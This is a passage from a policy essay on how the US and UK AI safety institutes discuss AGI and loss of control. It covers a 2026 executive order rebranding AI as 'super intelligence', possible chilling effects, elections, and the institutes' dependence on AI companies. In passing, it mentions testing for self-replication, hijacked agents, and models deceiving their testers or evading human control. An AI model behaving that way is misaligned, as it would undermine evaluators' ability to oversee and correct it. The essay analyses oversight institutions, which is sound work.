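| June 2025 | US: renaming statement | Weapons, cyberattacks, hidden flaws in foreign AI; no AGI or existential risk | Nothing |
| Sept 2025 | US: DeepSeek evaluation | Hijacked agents and weak safeguards | Performance, cost, security, censorship |
| Dec 2025 | UK: *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Loss of control; AGI plausible in the coming years | Two years of trends, including self-replication |
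| July 2026 | US and UK: Kimi K3 assessment | Offensive cyber operations | Cyber abilities and safeguards |

### "Super intelligence" becomes an official term

In *'Super Intelligence'*, published on the news site Defense One on 23 September, Croxton (2026) reported that President Trump was rebranding AI with a term specialists already used for something else. On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which made the name official across the executive branch.

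Trump's order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, opens by claiming that current technology far exceeds what scientists had in mind when they coined "artificial intelligence". It says that frontier systems increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". But two sections later it defines super intelligence broadly, as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence.

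That law is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, in pursuit of objectives set by people. Mondaq's legal commentary *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* concludes that the order changes the terminology but not the law's scope. A spam filter fits the definition because it predicts which messages are junk and decides where to put them, so a federal agency should now call it super intelligence.

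NIST changed its website the day after Trump signed the order. Its page *Super intelligence*, which dates from June 2017, was last modified on the afternoon of 30 September 2026. The page covers the agency's research, testing, guidelines and standards, and lists the 2023 AI risk framework under the new heading. The work itself had not changed, and the description of the picture at the top still refers to "different areas of AI". In a notice quoted by Mondaq, NIST said it was updating its communications "as directed".

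NIST (2025) summarised the centre's mission in 2025 as helping industry and government with "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". NIST makes the same substitution on the centre's page under its new name, where this phrase has "SI" in place of "AI". The centre has also published guidance, listed by NIST, titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. Under the order's definition, the guidance covers any AI system in training, but a reader in 2023 would have taken it for advice on what to do if a machine more intelligent than any human went wrong during testing.

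Others were using the term to mean much more. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote in November that his team would adopt it too, but only for agents that pursue goals persistently and beat human experts in several respects. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, he argued that today's best models already qualify "by any commonsense definition". He also recommended that, for clarity, this and future administrations avoid applying the word to just any algorithm.

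Some Democrats wanted to ban the same thing, artificial superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to do so the week before Trump signed his order. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bills define superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in most cognitive fields or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

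| Who uses the term | What it means | Does a spam filter count? | Do the best models of 2026 count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Anything federal law calls AI | Yes | Yes |
| Hammond | Persistent, goal-directed agents that beat experts in several respects | No | Yes, in his view |
| Sanders and Casar | AI that surpasses people in most fields, or could destroy or disempower humanity | No | Somebody would have to test them |
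| Nick Bostrom | An intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field | No | Somebody would have to test them |

Only the first definition makes capability irrelevant. Agencies can now apply the name to existing AI "without demonstrating any additional capabilities", as Space.com pointed out in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. So when the centre calls itself a body for super intelligence, it is making no claim about how close anyone is to AGI.

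The reasons given for the change had little to do with testing. Trump told reporters that the phrase "artificial intelligence" was like "fake news" and that the technology was far bigger than the internet, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. Hindustan Times said the purpose was to improve public opinion of AI at a time when 71% of people in one poll wanted stricter guardrails. Trump chose "superintelligence", a word previously used mostly as a warning, because it sounded impressive.

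The order may cause practical problems for testers, because specialists used the word for a particular possibility and officials can no longer use it that way without confusion. The order does not mention "artificial general intelligence", so in principle the centre could still write about AGI. But Trump also told agencies that they "will not acknowledge" the words "artificial intelligence" in any applicable setting, and a cautious press officer might avoid a phrase that contains both words.

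The definition may change. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities described in its opening section. Under the order, the proposal goes to the president, not to Congress as Stan (2026) wrote in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order doesn't require Kratsios to publish the proposal and that only Congress can change the law. If Congress did adopt a definition based on capability, someone would have to assess which systems counted as super intelligence. The centre would be an obvious choice, and its assessments would be contentious.

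### A chill from the disputes

One possible explanation is a chilling effect, in which officials and researchers saw what happened when newspapers linked a colleague to EA and began to avoid the subjects that had attracted attention. If so, references to AGI and loss of control should have declined soon after October 2023 in Britain and soon after March 2024 in the United States.

In Britain, the institute referred to both more often, and only ministers pulled back. Sunak had talked of "super intelligence", but Viscount Camrose promised equal emphasis on safety and innovation, and Kyle later described loss of control without using the phrase. They were responding mainly to complaints about a focus on remote risks and neglect of opportunities, and most of the people complaining never mentioned EA.

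The American evidence is harder to interpret because the US institute had published almost nothing before VentureBeat's story. The best substitute for earlier publications is Biden's 2023 order, which listed weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control as dangers. Four months after the story, the institute's draft guidance covered the first two but not the third. That omission would be expected if the dispute had made the institute wary of discussing AGI, and it is the best evidence of such an effect at either institute.

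But the guidance's focus on misuse is a simpler explanation. Advice on stopping criminals from exploiting a model differs from advice on stopping the model from deceiving its testers, and in 2024 developers had established methods for the first but very few for the second. That autumn the institute was also willing to test how well models could do AI research, one of the abilities that most worries people who fear AGI. The agency had defended the appointment of Christiano, then the institute's head of AI safety, so it seems unlikely to have avoided his subject out of embarrassment.

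### Elections, mandates and model access

If elections explain the institutes' language, it should have changed in 2025, after the new governments took over, and in the United States it did. The word "safety" disappeared from the centre's name, and competition with China and the security of American technology became its main subjects. The order of September 2026 came directly from the president. Trump's return changed which measurable risks mattered, but it can't explain why AGI was missing from the centre's publications, because it had been missing under Biden too.

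The election is a poor explanation for the changes at the British institute. Labour renamed it and dropped bias as a focus, but the institute's work on self-replication, control and alignment grew during the following year.

If NIST's legal mandate and culture of measurement explain the US institute's language, it should have used little AGI language from the beginning, whoever was in power and whatever the newspapers reported. This explanation fits the American record up to September 2026 better than the others do. It also fits Hogarth's change of vocabulary in 2023, before the criticism began. Britain had no standards agency to impose such a culture, but ministers had promised to move the discussion towards evidence, and the UK institute waited until it had two years of results before it called AGI plausible.

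This explanation fits any outcome, because it attributes an institute's silence about AGI to a cautious culture and any statement about AGI to having gathered enough data. A fairer test is a case where measurement and politics conflict, such as the adoption of "super intelligence". NIST, an agency devoted to exact definitions, took a term with a settled technical meaning and within a day was applying it to everything from factory robots to language models. Its culture evidently did not stop it from following a direct order.

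Dependence on the companies is the hardest explanation to test, because it could predict two opposite behaviours. Neither institute can demand access to an unreleased model. The taskforce relied from the start on the companies' promise of "deep model access", and Hogarth's whole case for it was that companies should not be "marking their own homework". A dependent institute might play down alarming results to keep its access. But if AI Now is right that talk of AGI serves companies such as OpenAI, which say openly that they are trying to build it, a dependent institute would talk about AGI more.

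The visible effects of the institutes' dependence on AI companies concern the companies' reputations more than their predictions. The British institute withheld the names of the models in its May 2024 results, so readers learned what the models could do but not which companies made them. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were among the backers of its Alignment Project, which is awkward because the institute tests Anthropic's products. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give the US centre more money and support.

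The American centre's harshest published findings about named models concern Chinese ones, DeepSeek in 2025 and Kimi K3 in 2026. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the centre could test them without permission. This pattern could reflect a wish to stay in favour with American companies or the administration's instruction to study Chinese AI. Only a comparable report on an American model, published over the developer's objections, could distinguish between these explanations, and neither institute is known to have issued one.

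The centre's publications stopped in June 2026, which has made every explanation harder to test. The public would not know if the centre's staff reached any conclusion about AGI that summer.

### What staff have said

No current or former employee of either institute appears to have said publicly that the disputes over EA limited what they could write about AGI. VentureBeat's anonymous sources in 2024 feared that Christiano would have too much influence, which is a different complaint. The lack of such statements is only weak evidence that nobody felt constrained, because people who avoid a subject to protect their careers seldom say so, and some work at both institutes is secret.

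Staff publications count for more. Korbak and Irving used the word "superintelligence" in a paper's title while working for the British institute. In an August 2026 post, Christiano gave his estimate of the chance that methods of controlling AI would fail and said he would keep advising governments. By then his beliefs had drawn more public criticism than those of anyone else at either institute.

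Dislike of the name may be another reason for the silence about AGI. Benjamin Buchanan, the former White House adviser whose hiring the Washington Examiner investigated, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable AI within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's term, but that he didn't love the phrase "artificial general intelligence". He had never worked at the institute, and he said this after leaving government. Still, his remark shows that an official can expect something like AGI soon and dislike the name, so its absence from a document is poor evidence that the authors were afraid to use it.

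There is better evidence of pressure in 2026, though not pressure over EA. Two people who told the Associated Press about the centre's new reporting line feared repercussions for current staff, but the AP didn't report whether those staff could write freely about AGI.

The only instructions about vocabulary on public record concern the new name, "super intelligence". An internal NASA document obtained by Space.com requires staff to use it in new presentations and media interviews. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that a department cable extends the rule to emails, speeches and official titles. According to Arnold & Porter, Trump posted on 8 October that the White House considered anyone who said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". He named no penalty, but a government scientist would now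 have more reason to worry about saying "artificial intelligence" than "existential risk".
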